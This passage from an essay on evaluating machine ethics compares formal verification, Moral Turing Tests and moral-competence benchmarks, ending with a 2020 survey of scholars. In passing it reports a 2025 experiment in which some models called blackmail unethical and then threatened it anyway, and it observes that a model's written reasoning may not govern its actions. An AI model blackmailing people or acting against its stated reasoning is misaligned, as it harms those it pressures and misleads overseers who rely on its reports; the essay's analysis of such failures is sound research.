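3. **Decision.** The program works out which actions the norms allow. A second program goes through every combination of facts and confirms that none leads to a forbidden action and that each leaves the robot something it may do.
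4. **Execution.** Engineers check that the arm and the dispenser carry out the chosen action and nothing else.
5. **Record.** The robot stores the facts, the norm and the action, so that investigators can find the step that went wrong.

The third step gives stronger assurance than any behavioural test can. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, and a computer can check them all quickly, while a judge sees only a small sample of evenings. The rule would also show that the second robot's battery affected whether it accepted a refusal.

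However, the proof covers only the decision, so the robot can still fail by misreading the situation or by carrying out the decision incorrectly. Suppose it recognises a refusal 99% of the time, always decides correctly when it has the right facts, and carries out its decision correctly 99.5% of the time. It will then handle about 98.5% of refusals properly. In a home with 200 refusals a month, that leaves about three mistakes a month.

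The norms may also be bad. If the managers write "residents must take all their medicine", an inspector can prove that the robot will obey, and the man will get his tablet in his yoghurt. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan observe in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that researchers in the field have mostly checked how well a system implements a particular moral theory, which leaves open whether the theory was a good choice. Verification therefore brings back the disagreement about moral standards that Allen, Varner and Zinser hoped to avoid. Arnold and Scheutz can fairly reply that a robot that copies carers follows standards too, and that people can argue about written norms more easily than about unwritten habits.

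### Whether a neural network can be verified

An inspector can't read a language model's norms the way they could read MedEthEx's rule, because none of the model's billions of numerical settings stands for "don't deceive residents".

Engineers have proved some properties of small neural networks, including ones that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The proofs quickly become harder as networks grow. In many networks, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Proof programs can rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but large language models are vastly bigger than these networks. Somebody also has to state exactly what the proof should show. Engineers can define a nearby aircraft by its distance and angle, but nobody can list every sentence that would deceive a resident.

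Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explicit reasoning that Arnold and Scheutz want. An inspector can learn a lot from this reasoning but can't assume that it controls what the model does. In the 2025 experiment with an invented company, some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then made the threat anyway. Arnold and Scheutz's objection to judging a machine by its stated reasons applies equally to its written reasoning.

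A more practical approach is to verify the ordinary software around the model. A language model could talk to residents and propose what to do, while a short conventional program controls the dispenser and releases a tablet only if there is a record of consent. Engineers could prove that nothing the model writes will open the dispenser without that record.

The guarantee would cover the dispenser but not the conversation, so the robot could still lie to the man to get his consent. If the model also interprets his speech, it might record "leave it there, then" as agreement to take the tablet. Engineers can therefore verify some firm limits on what a language model does, but they have no comparable way to verify its moral judgement across the open range of situations the MTT was meant to cover.

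Any guarantee that does depend on the model may also expire. Dennis and colleagues point out that developers keep changing a chatbot's internal settings, safety rules, hidden instructions and tools, often without changing its name. They recommend that evaluators record the version, date and full configuration, keep copies of the outputs, and repeat the evaluation to measure how much the system has changed. A nursing home buying a robot that has passed an MTT should ask for the same information, because the robot may have changed since the test.

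### Assessing moral competence directly

Evaluators could instead keep testing behaviour but score it by how good it is, whether or not it looks human. The test would then no longer reward a machine for hiding that it is a machine or for making mistakes on purpose.

Dennis and colleagues think researchers have paid too much attention to dilemmas. In one of their examples, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla, who is also diabetic, has some in her house. Is Hal justified in breaking in? People enjoy arguing about such cases, but someone thinking of buying a machine has more basic questions. Would a household robot interrupt its work to stop a child falling down the stairs? Would a medical system put the patient first if its designers had a sponsorship deal with a drug company?

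Evaluators also need to say whether they are testing moral judgement or moral choice. A chatbot makes a moral judgement when it says that creating revenge porn is wrong. It makes a moral choice when it refuses a user's request to make pornographic images from a photo of an ex-partner. A chatbot could get the judgement right and still produce the images. Dennis and colleagues find that benchmarks for language models have mostly tested judgements.

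It also matters whether the machine is a program advising Hal or a robot that might break into the house itself. Dennis and colleagues hold that the right action for a person may be wrong for a machine in the same circumstances, which fits the finding that people judge the two by different norms. A test that scores a robot by how closely its actions match a person's can't account for this difference.

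Dennis and colleagues would also require a machine to explain its decisions by naming the considerations behind them. Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so they want a benchmark to accept a range of answers and perhaps score the reasons too. A nurse who disagrees with the robot can still see from its explanation that its decision was based on the right considerations but gave one of them more weight than she would have.

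Existing benchmarks meet only some of these demands, and several reintroduce imitation as a standard. MoralBench (2025) scores a model's answers using statistics on how people answered the same questions. The LLM Ethics Benchmark (2025) adapts psychological questionnaires and compares models with human baselines. On tests like these, a model can lose marks for holding an unusual view, even if it could defend that view well.

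Other recent benchmarks depend less on resemblance to human decisions. DailyDilemmas presents 1,360 everyday conflicts, each with two possible actions, and measures which values a model favours without treating either action as correct. UniMoral, which covers six languages, also tests whether a model can identify the factors behind a decision and predict its consequences. In Morables, models must identify the morals of 709 fables and short stories. Even strong models sometimes contradicted themselves when the choice was framed differently, and they had probably seen many of the fables in training.

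The five tasks in *Discerning What Matters* come closer to what Dennis and colleagues want, because the raters compared the quality of answers at each stage, from finding the relevant features to asking for missing information. Zhu and Lazar's checklists are stricter in one way, because philosophers decided beforehand what a good analysis should cover. But a rater may prefer a well-written answer to a wise one, and a philosopher's checklist may leave out a good point that only the machine made. Both methods start from a written case, so they do little to test moral sensitivity. Dennis and colleagues want future benchmarks to allow for machines that take in information through sensors.

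Dennis and colleagues knew of no benchmark from the older machine-ethics tradition that researchers outside its original team were using. They also note that people build machines to do a job, and that the most ethical choice may not be the most efficient. A robot that discussed every tablet for half an hour might score very well on consent but leave half the residents without their medicine.

### What scholars said in 2020

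In *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021) asked 50 scholars who had published on AI ethics to sort 45 statements on a scale from −5 (disagree most) to +5 (agree most). One statement was that evaluators should use a Moral Turing Test to judge the moral behavior of autonomous systems. Another was that they should evaluate machines by verifying transparency, accountability and predictability.

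The researchers then grouped scholars who had sorted the statements similarly and found five perspectives. The supplement to *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents* gives the position of each statement in each perspective.

| Perspective | Scholars who defined it | Use a Moral Turing Test | Use verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral machines are unavoidable and worth building | 13 | −2 | +2 |
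| Verified machines are ethical enough | 9 | 0 | +5 |
| Machines should be uncertain about morality | 8 | −3 | +1 |
| Machines can't be moral agents | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Machines will be better moral agents than people | 3 | +1 | +4 |

Verification ranks above the MTT in all five perspectives. One scholar from the first group objected to the test because "humans are flawed and not every human acts as ethical as possible." A machine that seems human must therefore fall short as well. This scholar would let designers consider ordinary people's moral views but not use them as the test. A scholar from the second group favoured verification because a wrong decision or a malicious hack could be disastrous, and also wanted investigators to examine every accident and near miss.

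Oddly, the only perspective with a positive score for the MTT is the one that expects machines to surpass people. It also gives the lowest possible score to the idea that machines should use society's preferences to resolve dilemmas. People with these views might prefer the comparative MTT, which a better-than-human machine can pass, but the statement's wording leaves the version unclear. Only three scholars defined this perspective, so a score of +1 is weak evidence of support for the MTT.

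The scores reflect priorities more than approval. Participants had to spread the statements across the whole scale, so a scholar who mildly liked the MTT might still have put it below zero to make room for statements that seemed more important. The wording also favoured verification, because few people oppose transparency and accountability, whereas the MTT is a specific and disputed proposal. Martinho and colleagues invited 277 scholars, about 18% of whom took part, and designed the study to identify viewpoints, not to measure how common each one is.

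The scholars answered in the second half of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when many of the best-known artificial moral agents were still programs with explicit rules. Verification was realistic for those programs. Scholars evaluating a language model today might still prefer verification, but they would have to explain how to handle the parts of the model that nobody can verify.
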